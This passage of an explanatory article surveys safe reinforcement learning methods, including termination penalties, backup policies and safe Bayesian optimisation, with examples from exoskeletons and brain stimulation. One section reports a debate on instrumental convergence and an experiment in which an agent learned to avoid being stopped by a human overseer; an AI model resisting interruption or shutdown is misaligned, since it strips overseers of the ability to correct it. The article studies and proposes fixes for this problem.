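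The proof assumes that there is no discounting, that C is above zero, and that every unsafe state ends the episode. It also guarantees only the smallest achievable risk, so if every route to the goal crosses loose ground, the robot will still sometimes fall.

For the 20-step walk, with rewards from −1 to +10 and a choice between walking and falling, C is 1 and the formula gives a penalty of about 220. Adding the shortcut with a 1 per cent risk reduces C to 0.01 and raises the penalty to about 22,000. Both penalties are large enough to keep the robot safe, but they are far higher than the 10 and 406 it needs. ROSARL also states that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, but a penalty of 50 is enough for the walk without the shortcut. Read literally, the definition also makes C zero whenever two policies are equally safe everywhere, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that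 can choose between two safe routes. The formula is best understood as a cautious upper estimate for simple tasks.

In practice, nobody knows D or C for a walking machine. Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns, by subtracting the highest return it has expected in any state from the lowest, which amounts to setting C to 1. When the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives the current estimate as its reward. This lowers the returns it expects and so increases the next penalty, which means the agent needs accidents to learn how severe the penalty should be.

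The first test of the method used a small grid with a patch of lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The second test used a harder version of a Safety Gym navigation task, in which any collision with a hazard ended the episode. An ordinary learning algorithm and two constrained ones, including CPO, learned short, risky routes and collided often. Adding the learned penalty to the ordinary algorithm made collisions far less frequent but lowered its returns.

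When the researchers restored the original rule, under which a collision doesn't end the episode, the method still had fewer unsafe steps than competing methods but performed poorly on the task. This weakness is serious for a wearable device, because many injuries to a wearer don't end the walk. The method also treats every unsafe state as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that breaking a vase and hitting a baby, for example, should have different penalties.

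### Making an external limit cost the agent its future

The hazards in the Safety Gym test did not damage the simulated robot, but they mattered because the researchers chose to end the episode when the robot touched one. A designer can treat any limit the same way, including one that protects a person, but ending the episode at every small violation is crude. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) presents a gentler version, Constraints as Terminations, in which a violation only raises the probability of termination.

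Training begins with a batch of simulated steps under the current policy. For each step, the program measures how far the robot exceeded each limit, if at all, and divides this excess by a running average of the largest excess in recent batches. The result, capped at 1, is multiplied by pᵢ, the highest termination probability that the designer allows for limit i. The largest of these numbers becomes the termination probability δ (delta) for the step:

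δ = the largest value, over all limits i, of  pᵢ × min(1, excessᵢ / largest recent excessᵢ)

The program then multiplies the reward for that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ, so they count for less, and an ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy. The robot continues after a violation instead of stopping or returning to the start, so it can learn to recover.

For example, the robot in the experiments had a torque limit of 3 newton-metres per joint. Suppose it applies 4, which is 1 over the limit, the largest recent excess is 2, and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its reward from that step on. *Hard* limits have a pᵢ of 1, so a large enough violation removes all future reward. For *soft* limits, pᵢ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which let the robot explore at first and made the limits stricter later.

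The same calculation can deter an agent from harming a bystander. An agent that earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.99 expects about 100 points. Suppose pushing past somebody would gain it 4 extra points. If the push has a δ of 0.1, the agent expects 90 per cent of 104 points, or 93.6, so it does better not to push. If δ is only 0.02, it expects 101.9 and pushes. The bystander's safety also depends partly on how much reward the agent expects without pushing. If that is only 10 points, a push with a δ of 0.1 raises it to 12.6, so the agent pushes.

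Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 limits. In simulation on flat ground, the policy exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for an earlier constrained method, and it earned more reward. Two stricter versions, one that ended the reward at any violation and one that treated every limit as hard, earned no reward. An untrained robot breaks some limit at almost every moment, so under these versions it had no reward to learn from.

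The researchers then tested their policies on the real robot, which had to climb stairs, a slope and a platform about its own height. When they defined the task by rewards, the robot succeeded in 79.4 per cent of attempts and broke the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. When they defined the task as a constraint, success rose to 90.6 per cent and torque violations to 1.7 per cent. These were strong results in 2024, and the method is still used, including for a humanoid policy in a 2026 test. But the limits on Solo-12 either protected the robot or made its gait look natural, so the experiment is not direct evidence that the method protects people.

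Hard limits can work if training introduces them gradually. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) uses hard terminations because the robot has no chance of recovering from a violation mid-flip. Training starts with relaxed limits and tightens them as the policy improves.

Constraints as Terminations has the same problem with negative rewards. When the expected future reward is negative, losing part of it benefits the agent, so the method assumes that rewards are never negative. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, show that even a few negative terms cause trouble. Suppose a robot earns 5 points for its task and loses 3 for using too much power. If it also breaks a torque limit with a δ of 0.5, the power penalty shrinks to 1.5. Working the motors hard tends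 to increase both power and torque, so the penalty weakens just when the designer needs it. They replace every penalty with a positive reward that shrinks as the unwanted quantity grows. They also stress that soft limits are strong preferences rather than guarantees, because the best policy will still break one when the gain is large enough.

The scaling can also fail when one phase of a task produces much larger violations than another. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated spacecraft to approach tumbling debris, grip it and stop its rotation. If a limit's largest violations come during the approach, they set the scale for the whole mission. If pᵢ were 0.25 and the approach had produced an excess of 100, an excess of 2 during the grip would produce a δ of only 0.005. The researchers split such limits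 into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The policy succeeded in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. An exoskeleton that helps its wearer both stand up and walk could have the same problem, because forces that are normal in one movement may be dangerous in the other.

Survival is also a poor measure of total harm. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* gives a simple example in which an agent's survival score stays the same while its expected total cost grows without limit. Once an agent has lost nearly all of its future reward, another violation takes away almost nothing more. Still, the paper's approach suits limits that indicate a movement is going wrong. On a simulated human body with 90 muscles and limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use, one of the paper's algorithms matched the most realistic gait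 of an earlier method. It reached its best result after 21 million steps, while the earlier method took 90 million.

### An agent has to learn what it can lose

Some people draw a much broader conclusion from termination, that almost any reward will teach a machine to preserve itself. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a 2019 online exchange, the computer scientist Stuart Russell defends this view with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which, as he had put it earlier, "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would add safeguards to the objective. Russell compared the problem to externalities in economics, because a system pursuing an objective may damage whatever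 the objective leaves out, such as the pushed bystander.

An experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) supports the first half of Russell's argument. A human expert could end the episode by stopping the agent, and being stopped carried a reward of zero. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success at the task collapsed because avoiding them outweighed everything else. The researchers solved this by still counting the value of the next state after a stop, so that being stopped no longer cut off the agent's expected future reward. A machine that learns to resist being stopped is dangerous, even if the stop button was there to keep it safe.

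Even if reward teaches a robot to protect itself, the robot may still need protection while it learns. Without that protection, its makers could build another each time it destroyed itself, copy over the old one's memory and record a negative reward for the last action. This may be reasonable for a program in a simulator, where a new copy costs almost nothing. With an exoskeleton, each failure might break a motor and hurt the wearer.

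The argument also describes what a trained agent would do. *review of debate on instrumental convergence* holds that the participants, who also discussed whether machines would seek power, should have debated how likely such behaviour is to be optimal or, depending on the threat, how likely an agent is to learn it. In this view, a reward shapes what the agent learns but doesn't give it a goal at the start. If a new agent expects a return of zero from every state, V in the earlier formula is zero, and a step that ends the episode is worth exactly as much as one that doesn't. The agent starts to treat a fall as a loss only once it has learned to earn reward by staying upright. A separate fall penalty doesn't remove the problem, since the agent has to fall to discover the penalty.

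## Why are low-reward states costly outside a simulator?

In a simulator, an agent can fall thousands of times without damaging anything. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used one graphics card to train walking policies for two humanoid robots. They simulated thousands of copies of a robot at once and, in the hardest version, pushed each copy every one to three seconds. If anything but a foot touched the ground, that copy's episode ended. A fall therefore cut off at most the rest of a 20-second episode, while the other copies kept practising and the learning algorithm gained an example of what not to do.

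Standard methods visit many low-reward states because nothing in them limits exploration. Some mix in random actions and also add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching states the agent has rarely visited. On a physical machine, this bonus may lead the agent into states that are rarely visited because they break the machine.

### What a real failure adds

The most obvious extra cost is repair. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) adds mechanical wear and the wages of whoever watches the robot and sets it upright again. Failures can also cause delays. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* (Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues, 2024), a hardware fault and an unrelated illness kept one participant away for three weeks.

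The worst outcome is harm to a person, and with some devices a small error can cause it. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) warn in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* that slightly too much current in the wrong part of the brain is enough to start a seizure, and that the safe range differs between patients.

A failure may also prevent the agent from continuing. Someone hurt while wearing a device the agent controls may leave the session. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a system's owners usually demand a minimum level of performance before they let a learning program control it.

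In a 2019 paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems. One is that the agent must respect safety limits. It may also have to learn from old logs or from very few trials, handle many continuous variables at once, and act on incomplete information about a system that changes. Rewards may be vague or reflect competing goals, operators want explanations, and decisions have to be made in time. Effects may also be delayed, as in drug therapy, where the reward may come months after the action. The researchers add that there is rarely a good simulator, and that often only one copy of the real system exists.

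The simulator problem has eased a great deal since then for walking machines. *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* reports a controller trained entirely in simulation. Without further tuning, its torque patterns on the real device had an average correlation of 0.82 with the simulated ones. In *UniExo*, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) ran their hip controller on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and used it on six people at four treadmill speeds without retuning it for each person. The shortage of trials and the need for fast decisions are therefore smaller obstacles now, at least for this kind of device.

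The simulators are still wrong in places. Bao and colleagues point to simulated motors that deliver any torque instantly and small errors in the friction and stiffness of the ground. Li and colleagues found that activity in a hamstring muscle changed differently in several participants than in the simulated walker. Improving the simulator also doesn't determine what the safety limits should be or reveal what the reward leaves out.

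### How many trials can a person give?

Before training their exoskeleton controller, Yuan and colleagues needed a simulated person to wear it. Using a model with 80 leg muscles, they trained separate policies for walking, turning, running and walking backwards. Each policy took between 2.9 and 4.9 billion steps. At 100 steps a second, that is 11 to 19 months of continuous movement, but training in simulation took only 22 to 37 hours. Bao and colleagues give a lower figure for two-legged robots, tens of millions of interactions, which they equate with months of operation. That seems too long, since 50 million steps at 100 a second would take less than six days, but the newer step counts from Yuan and colleagues do amount to months.

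Trials on people have been small. Lakmazaheri and colleagues tuned the torque of ankle exoskeletons for ten healthy adults over 65. Louie, Petrucci and colleagues searched for the best pulse frequency in two patients with electrodes in the brain (*Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease*, 2021). Wei, Yi and colleagues tuned spinal stimulation in one patient (*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, 2024).

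| Source | Who or what performed the trials | Number of trials | Length of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | A simulated walker, for one skill | 2.9 to 4.9 billion steps | 0.01 seconds |
| Lakmazaheri and colleagues | Healthy adults over 65 | 24 settings a session, 96 in all | 2 minutes |
| Li and colleagues | Able-bodied adults | 30 comparisons of two settings | 30 seconds per setting |
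| Louie and colleagues | Patients with Parkinson's disease | 30 to 36 settings on one visit, 8 on the next | A 20-second measurement |
| Wei and colleagues | One patient with spinal stimulation | About 500 | 0.8 seconds |

A session with the ankle exoskeleton contained 48 minutes of walking under new settings, or 288,000 time steps at 100 a second. Matching the smallest of the simulated training runs would take about 10,000 such sessions, or 55 years at one session every other day.

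The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simulated walker had to learn to control 80 muscles, while the older adults could already walk and the software had to choose only four numbers describing the torque. But designers keep the search that small because people can't give more trials. Lakmazaheri and colleagues usually left one to four days between sessions for rest. Louie and colleagues' patients had been off their Parkinson's medication for at least 16 hours and found it difficult to finish. Wei and colleagues could run many more trials because a burst of stimulation is much shorter than a walk. *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* (Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) describes psychiatric brain stimulation, where weeks pass between one setting and the next.

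With so few trials, a failure that ends the session also means losing the trials that would have followed. Suppose a session has room for 24 settings, and each has a 5 per cent chance of ending the session through a fall or pain. The session then reaches about 14 settings on average, and only 29 per cent of sessions get through all 24.

### States with no way back

Outside a simulator, some failures can't be undone. A transition is *irreversible* if no policy can bring the agent back afterwards. For example, a helicopter that has crashed can't take off again by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most guarantees of efficient learning for ordinary exploration methods assume an *ergodic* environment, in which some policy can reach any state from any other. In such an environment, the agent can eventually recover from every mistake.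 A simulator with a reset button is ergodic in practice, even if the system it simulates is not.

It would be too strict to demand that the agent can always return, since nearly every real machine has some small chance of breaking. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a probability δ (delta, here a safety level rather than a chance of termination). The agent explores from a home state s₀ until somebody recalls it at an unknown time T, when it is in state S_T. Its exploration is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which:

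P(the agent gets from S_T back to s₀) ≥ δ

The probability reflects both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. For the helicopter, the condition means it can land safely with probability δ whenever the experiment ends.

This makes safety a property of policies instead of single states or actions. In one of their examples, a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action in the same state, but the unsafe one then repeats a risky move until it fails. Likewise, an exoskeleton's motor may survive an overload on one step but not on every step. Knowing that some way back exists isn't enough either. If exactly one of two paths leads out of the valley and the rover can't tell which, it may choose wrongly and get stuck.

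The main test used a simulated rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre map of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. An ordinary exploration method got stuck this way early on and scored 3,214 on a measure of how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed. With δ at 0.98, the score more than doubled to 7,680 because the rover was less likely to get stuck. With δ at 0.70, which allowed a 30 per cent chance of losing the rover, it could explore more freely and scored 35,975. That risk might be acceptable for mapping Mars, but it wouldn't be for treating a patient.

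Being able to return is a poor test of harm to a person, however. An exoskeleton could strain its wearer's knee and still walk back to where it started. This counts as a return if the model's state leaves out the knee, and even if the state includes it, the condition may be met once the knee heals six weeks later. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that sets a deadline for the return, but a wearer who recovers quickly has still been in pain. People also tire and learn, so the condition, taken literally, is impossible to meet with a person. Lakmazaheri and colleagues repeated one standard setting in every block of trials because their participants were still adapting to the device. A designer therefore has to decide which parts of the state must be recoverable.

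### Danger before the reward falls

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from industrial plants, where a wrong action can wreck the equipment. They call a transition *fatal* if its reward is below a threshold τ (tau). They then sort states by whether the agent can still avoid a fatal transition:

- A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens.
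- A state is *critical* if the agent can still avoid one, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are safe.

A *backup policy* leads the agent from a critical state back to a safe one. Many plants already have such a policy in their old controller, which may be inefficient but keeps the equipment intact.

Their test problem shows why the agent needs a backup policy well before anything looks wrong. A simulated gas turbine earns more with more fuel, but too much fuel makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages it. At each step, the controller can change the fuel f by 0.05 or leave it alone. The new humming h and the reward r are then:

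h = 2 × f × (previous humming), but at least f/5

r = 4f² − ((h − f/5) / 5)²

The threshold τ is −1. Above a fuel level of 0.5, existing humming grows at every step. Suppose the fuel is at 0.95 and the humming at 1, and the controller starts cutting fuel as fast as it can:

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.95 | 1.0 | 3.58 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 3.1 | 2.56 |
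| 3 | 0.80 | 4.9 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 7.3 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 10.3 | −2.15 |

The starting state is already supercritical, even though its reward is about three times the 1.166 that the best policy earns on average. No other sequence of actions would help, because the fuel needs nine steps to fall to 0.5. An alarm based on the current reward would sound at step 5, too late to prevent the damage.

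Hans and colleagues instead estimate the lowest reward that will follow if the agent takes an action and then switches to the backup policy. If this estimate is below τ, the agent doesn't take the action. In both of their experiments, the agent explored much of the turbine's safe range without a fatal transition, and one learning method found the best policy from the data. But the simulated turbine had no randomness, and they had not yet tried the method on a real plant. Moldovan and Abbeel object that the method relies on the best estimate of what an action will do and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. When they gave their simulated Mars rover a safety rule based on average predictions, it did as badly as it had with no rule, even with the safety level set to 0.98.

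Backup policies are still in use. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) trained one to make a robot arm dodge moving obstacles, and used it to replace actions that were too likely to cause a collision. But a backup policy only helps if there is still time to act. In *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Losalka and Scarlett (2022) observe that it may be impossible to change a drug dose once the patient has received it.

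### When does low reward mean unsafe?

Hans and colleagues define fatal transitions through the reward, which assumes that damage always produces a low reward. Losalka and Scarlett contrast a problem where this assumption holds with one where it fails. A drone with badly chosen control settings performs poorly and may crash, so safety means keeping performance above a floor. With many cancer drugs, both the benefit and the toxicity rise with the dose, so the danger lies at the high end and safety requires a ceiling instead.

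Whether the safety limit is a floor or a ceiling on the score matters because learning pushes the score upwards. A drone that gets better at flying moves away from its floor, while a program that gets better at choosing effective doses moves towards the ceiling, as Losalka and Scarlett point out. The brain-stimulation trial may show the same tendency. Louie and colleagues scored only muscle stiffness, so nothing in the score favoured stopping at a lower frequency. Their program settled on the highest frequency each patient could tolerate, 155 hertz for one and 185 for the other, although the patients preferred frequencies between 70 and 110. Neither was harmed, and two patients are a very small sample.

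Uncertainty can also push a program towards the edges of the permitted range. In simulations by Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, common search methods spent too many of their trials there when the treatment's effect was weak, because predictions are least certain at the edges. The program was given the exact safety limit in these simulations. With a real patient, the limit it was given might be slightly off, and some of those trials would then be unsafe.

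Reward and safety can therefore combine in four ways. The table gives an example of each for the hip exoskeleton, using invented rewards. It also compares two minimum reward thresholds with a separate safety limit.

| Case | Example | Reward | Floor of 5 | Floor of −10 | Separate safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward, safe | Well-timed assistance | 10 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
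| Low reward, safe | Standing still, motors off | 0 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Low reward, unsafe | A fall | −50 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| High reward, unsafe | Easier walking, but more torque than the hip can take | 12 | Allows | Allows | Blocks |

The floor of 5 blocks the fall but also forbids standing still, which is often the best response when something seems wrong. Lowering the floor to −10 fixes this. But a floor would have to be above 12 to block the excessive torque, and that would also block good assistance. A ceiling of 11 would block the torque but not the fall.

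A threshold on reward alone can thus police the crash, provided that every kind of damage lowers the reward, that harmless inactivity stays above the threshold, and that the program checks the rewards still to come as well as the present one. The overdose needs a measure of its own. Wei and colleagues write the problem with two unknown functions, f for how well a setting x works and g for how safe it is:

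maximize f(x), subject to g(x) ≥ 0 in every trial

Losalka and Scarlett agree that the difference between the drone and the drug no longer matters once reward and safety are separate functions like these. The designer must then find a measurable quantity to use as g. Louie and colleagues found side effects too hard to quantify accurately, so a clinician changed each frequency by hand and watched the patient.

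## How can an agent explore without entering unsafe states?

No method can guarantee safe exploration without some prior knowledge. Suppose an exoskeleton has tried every torque up to 8 newton-metres on two wearers, with identical results, but 9 newton-metres would strain one wearer's hip and leave the other comfortable. A program that has only the trial data must treat both wearers alike, so it either never tries 9 or eventually injures the first one. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) similarly argues that an agent can't rule out entering an unsafe state if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next. It adds that safe exploration is also hopeless unless the agent starts somewhere safe.

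Methods for safe exploration rely on knowledge that the designer supplies. Some start from a controller that already works, or keep one ready as a backup. Others assume that safety changes only gradually between similar settings. These methods' guarantees hold only if this knowledge is correct.

### Starting from a controller that works

One way to use an existing controller is to record its actions and repeat the one from the most similar state. When García and Fernández tried this on their simulated helicopter, the copy still crashed continuously after 100 episodes and 600,000 stored examples. Each small difference between the copy and the original takes the helicopter into a slightly less familiar state, where the next error tends to be larger.

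PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), a 2012 method, uses a copy of the original controller in known states and the original controller itself in unknown ones. A state is known if its distance to the nearest stored example is at most θ (theta), the average distance between consecutive states when the original controller is running. When the original controller acts in an unknown state, the program stores what it did as a new example. After enough episodes, the copy handles almost every step.

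The program then tries to improve on the copy by adding small random noise to its actions. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, sets how much risk the agent takes. If the noise leads to an unknown state, the original controller takes over until the agent is back in a known one. The program keeps a changed action only if it gave a better result than expected, and learns only from episodes whose return is within about 5 per cent of the best so far.

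On the helicopter, the original controller averaged a return of about −78,000 per episode, where numbers closer to zero are better. With the noise level σ at 0.0009, PI-SRL averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 training episodes and never crashed in ten such runs. Ten times as much noise improved the average to about −15,000 but caused some crashes. Increasing the noise further caused more crashes without improving the return. An evolutionary method that had won a 2009 helicopter competition averaged about −14,000, with considerably more crashes than PI-SRL.

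Halving the loss without a crash is a good result, but it depends on finding the right σ. García and Fernández recommend starting with almost no noise and increasing it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes high. If the method were used on a patient, this search could itself cause injuries. They acknowledge that the method is completely safe only if it stops after copying the controller.

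Even the copied policy is safe only under the conditions in which it was learned. When the researchers tripled the random steering disturbance in their car-parking task after the copying stage, the car hit the wall repeatedly, even with σ at zero. PI-SRL measures how familiar a state is, which is only a proxy for how close it is to danger.

### Expanding a region of safe settings

If the device can measure safety directly, a program can use those measurements to predict which untried settings are safe. SafeOpt, published in 2015, and its successor StageOpt both do this. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) used StageOpt to tune spinal stimulation for a patient. Both algorithms tune settings, such as the peak torque of an exoskeleton, and keep the setting fixed during each trial. Each trial gives noisy measurements of the setting's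 usefulness, f(x), and its safety, g(x). Setting x is safe if g(x) is at least a threshold h.

A *Gaussian process* turns these measurements into predictions. It is a probability distribution over functions, and gives an average prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for every setting, including those that nobody has tried. The standard deviation is small near settings with many measurements and grows further away. A function called the *kernel* determines how quickly it grows, by specifying how similar the results of two nearby settings should be. The algorithm then calculates a lower and an upper bound on safety:

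ℓ(x) = μ(x) − β × s(x)

u(x) = μ(x) + β × s(x)

The number β sets how conservative the bounds are. The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds it has found so far, so a later measurement can't loosen them.

At the start there are no measurements, so the Gaussian process can't certify any setting. The designer therefore supplies a *safe seed set*, one or more settings known to be safe before learning starts. The designer also supplies a slope limit L, or *Lipschitz constant*, which is the most that g can change when the setting changes by one unit. If x is already in the safe set, the algorithm adds a new setting x′ whenever:

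ℓ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

The new setting, x′, is safe even if safety falls as steeply as the slope limit allows between x and x′.

Suppose there is a single setting, the threshold h is 0 and the slope limit L is 2. The seed is 1.0, and after a few trials there the lower bound on its safety is 0.6. Safety can fall by at most 2 per unit, so it can't reach zero within 0.3 of the seed. The algorithm can then try 1.3, and so on:

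| Setting tried | Lower bound on safety | Distance certified | New upper edge of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | 1.525 |

The expansion nearly stops at 1.5, either because the prediction there is too uncertain or because the true safety is low. In the first case, the average prediction might be 0.25 with an uncertainty margin of 0.2, which gives a lower bound of 0.05. Repeating the trial could reduce the margin to 0.05, raising the lower bound to 0.2 and moving the edge to 1.6. In the second case, if the true safety at 1.5 is only 0.05, repeating the trial cannot move the edge past 1.525.

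StageOpt's first stage focuses on trials that could expand the safe set. A safe setting is an *expander* if a true value equal to its upper bound would certify at least one new setting as safe. With a margin of 0.2, the upper bound at 1.5 is 0.45, which would move the edge of the safe set to 1.725, so 1.5 is an expander. The algorithm tries the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, updates the Gaussian process and recalculates the safe set. The stage ends when the gap at every expander is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

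The second stage searches the safe set for the most useful setting. A second Gaussian process predicts usefulness, and the algorithm tries the setting where the average prediction plus β times the standard deviation is highest. This favours settings whose predicted usefulness is high or uncertain. Applying this rule to the full range of settings would be dangerous, but here every candidate has already passed the safety test.

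On each trial, SafeOpt considers both the settings that could expand the safe set and those that could still be the most useful, and picks the one with the widest gap between its bounds. This means comparing uncertainty about usefulness with uncertainty about safety, which makes little sense if one is measured as a gripping force and the other as a temperature. StageOpt avoids the comparison by expanding the safe set first and then searching it for the most useful setting. Sui and colleagues point out that a clinician could also use the first stage to ask the patient only about comfort. In their simulations, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. But because its first stage ignores usefulness, it may use many trials to certify settings that nobody would want, which is a drawback when a session allows only 24 trials.

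### What the guarantee requires

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial of the expansion stage is safe. Within a finite number of trials, the stage also certifies as safe every setting that the slope rule can reach from the seed, up to the chosen tolerance. The second stage then finds a setting almost as good as the best one in that region, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

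The δ (delta) for safety covers the whole stage. If it is 0.1, at most one run in ten includes any unsafe trial. Many other methods limit the risk of each trial separately, which is a weaker guarantee. To compare one of these methods fairly over 100 trials, the researchers had to reduce its permitted risk to 0.001 per trial. This made the method so cautious that it failed to find the best setting.

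For the proof to work, β has to be large enough. In slightly changed notation, the formula is:

β = B + R × √( 2 × (I + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

R describes the size of the measurement noise, and I is the most that the trials so far could have revealed about the safety function. B is an upper limit on how irregular the function is, as measured by the kernel. A smaller δ or noisier measurements make β larger and the bounds wider. The designer has to choose B before seeing the function, and if B is too small, the bounds may be too narrow. The proof also assumes that the seed is safe and that the safety function doesn't change. Sui and colleagues note that in their clinical application, the second assumption means that the patient's condition doesn't improve.

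The slope limit is just as important. Suppose the true safety in the example is 0.6 at a setting of 1.0 and falls by 4 per unit, twice the assumed limit. It reaches zero at 1.15 and −0.6 at 1.3. The algorithm still certifies 1.3 as safe and may try it next. The measurement would then show that the limit was too low, but only after the wearer had been hurt. Safe trials can't confirm the limit either, because safety may fall more steeply just beyond the settings tried so far.

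Setting the limit L too high is safer but slower. With L at 8, a lower bound of 0.6 certifies settings as safe only within a distance of 0.075 instead of 0.3, so the algorithm needs many more trials to reach a good setting and may stop before it gets there.

Because slope limits are hard to estimate, Sui and colleagues also describe a version that leaves them out and accepts any setting whose own lower bound is above the threshold. This version still needs prior knowledge, which comes from the kernel. If the kernel treats 1.0 and 1.3 as more alike than they are, the bounds at 1.3 will be too narrow and the algorithm can make the same mistake.

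### When the agent has to travel

StageOpt can choose any setting in the safe set for its next trial. An agent that moves between states has less freedom, because it must travel to a state before it can measure anything there, and then leave again. Turchetta and colleagues extend the approach to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. It lets the agent visit a new state only if the state meets these conditions:

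- It is *safe*, meaning that a lower bound at a known state and the slope limit certify it.
- It is *reachable* in one move from a state that the agent may already use.
- It is *returnable*, meaning that a path through certified states leads from it back to the earlier ones.

For example, an exoskeleton may help its wearer squat. A deep squat could be comfortable, but standing up from it might take more torque than the limit allows. SafeMDP would exclude that state, even though it is safe and reachable, because the wearer would be stuck in it.

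From the permitted states, the algorithm picks the most uncertain expander, sends the agent there by the shortest certified path, takes a measurement and repeats. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and explores all of the region safely reachable from the start, up to a chosen tolerance. Moldovan and Abbeel had already required a way back for their Mars rover, but their method solves a large optimization problem at every step. SafeMDP handles safety and return separately, which takes much less computation.

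The test again used a simulated rover on real Martian terrain, an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the safety threshold at 25. The area included a hill the rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without entering the crater.

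Removing any part of the method made the result much worse. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a state with no safe way out. Without the slope threshold, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. When it measured the most uncertain safe place instead of the most uncertain expander, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The test was less strict than the theorem because the researchers fixed β at 2, a value meant to give safety at each step rather than over the whole run, and tuned the kernel to the terrain. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the result of each action in each state and that this result never varies. This is plausible for a slow rover but not for a leg that its own muscles can also move.

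### Safe regions beyond a gap

An algorithm that expands from a seed in this way can't cross an unsafe gap. Suppose settings from 1.0 to 1.5 are safe, those between 1.5 and 2.0 are unsafe, and those from 2.0 to 3.0 are safe again. The slope rule subtracts less for shorter distances, so any measurement in the first safe region that certified 2.1 would also certify the unsafe settings in between. A correct slope limit prevents this, so an algorithm that starts in the first region never reaches the second, even if the best setting is there.

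Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem when they tuned the controller of a simulated robot arm and found two separate safe regions. Their algorithm, GoSafeOpt, reaches the second region by starting trials that it may have to interrupt. It checks the arm's state many times a second and can switch to a different controller during the movement, whereas SafeOpt and StageOpt let every trial run to the end.

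It begins with a local stage much like SafeOpt. During each safe trial, it records every state the arm passes through and the controller settings in use. If the arm later reaches one of these states by another route, switching to the recorded settings will keep it safe from then on, because what happens next depends only on the present state and the controller. Each safe trial thus provides backup policies for many states without extra trials.

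In the global stage, the algorithm tries the most uncertain settings outside the safe set. At each check, it looks for a recorded pair of settings a and state x_s that satisfies:

ℓ(a) ≥ L × (distance from the present state to x_s + m)

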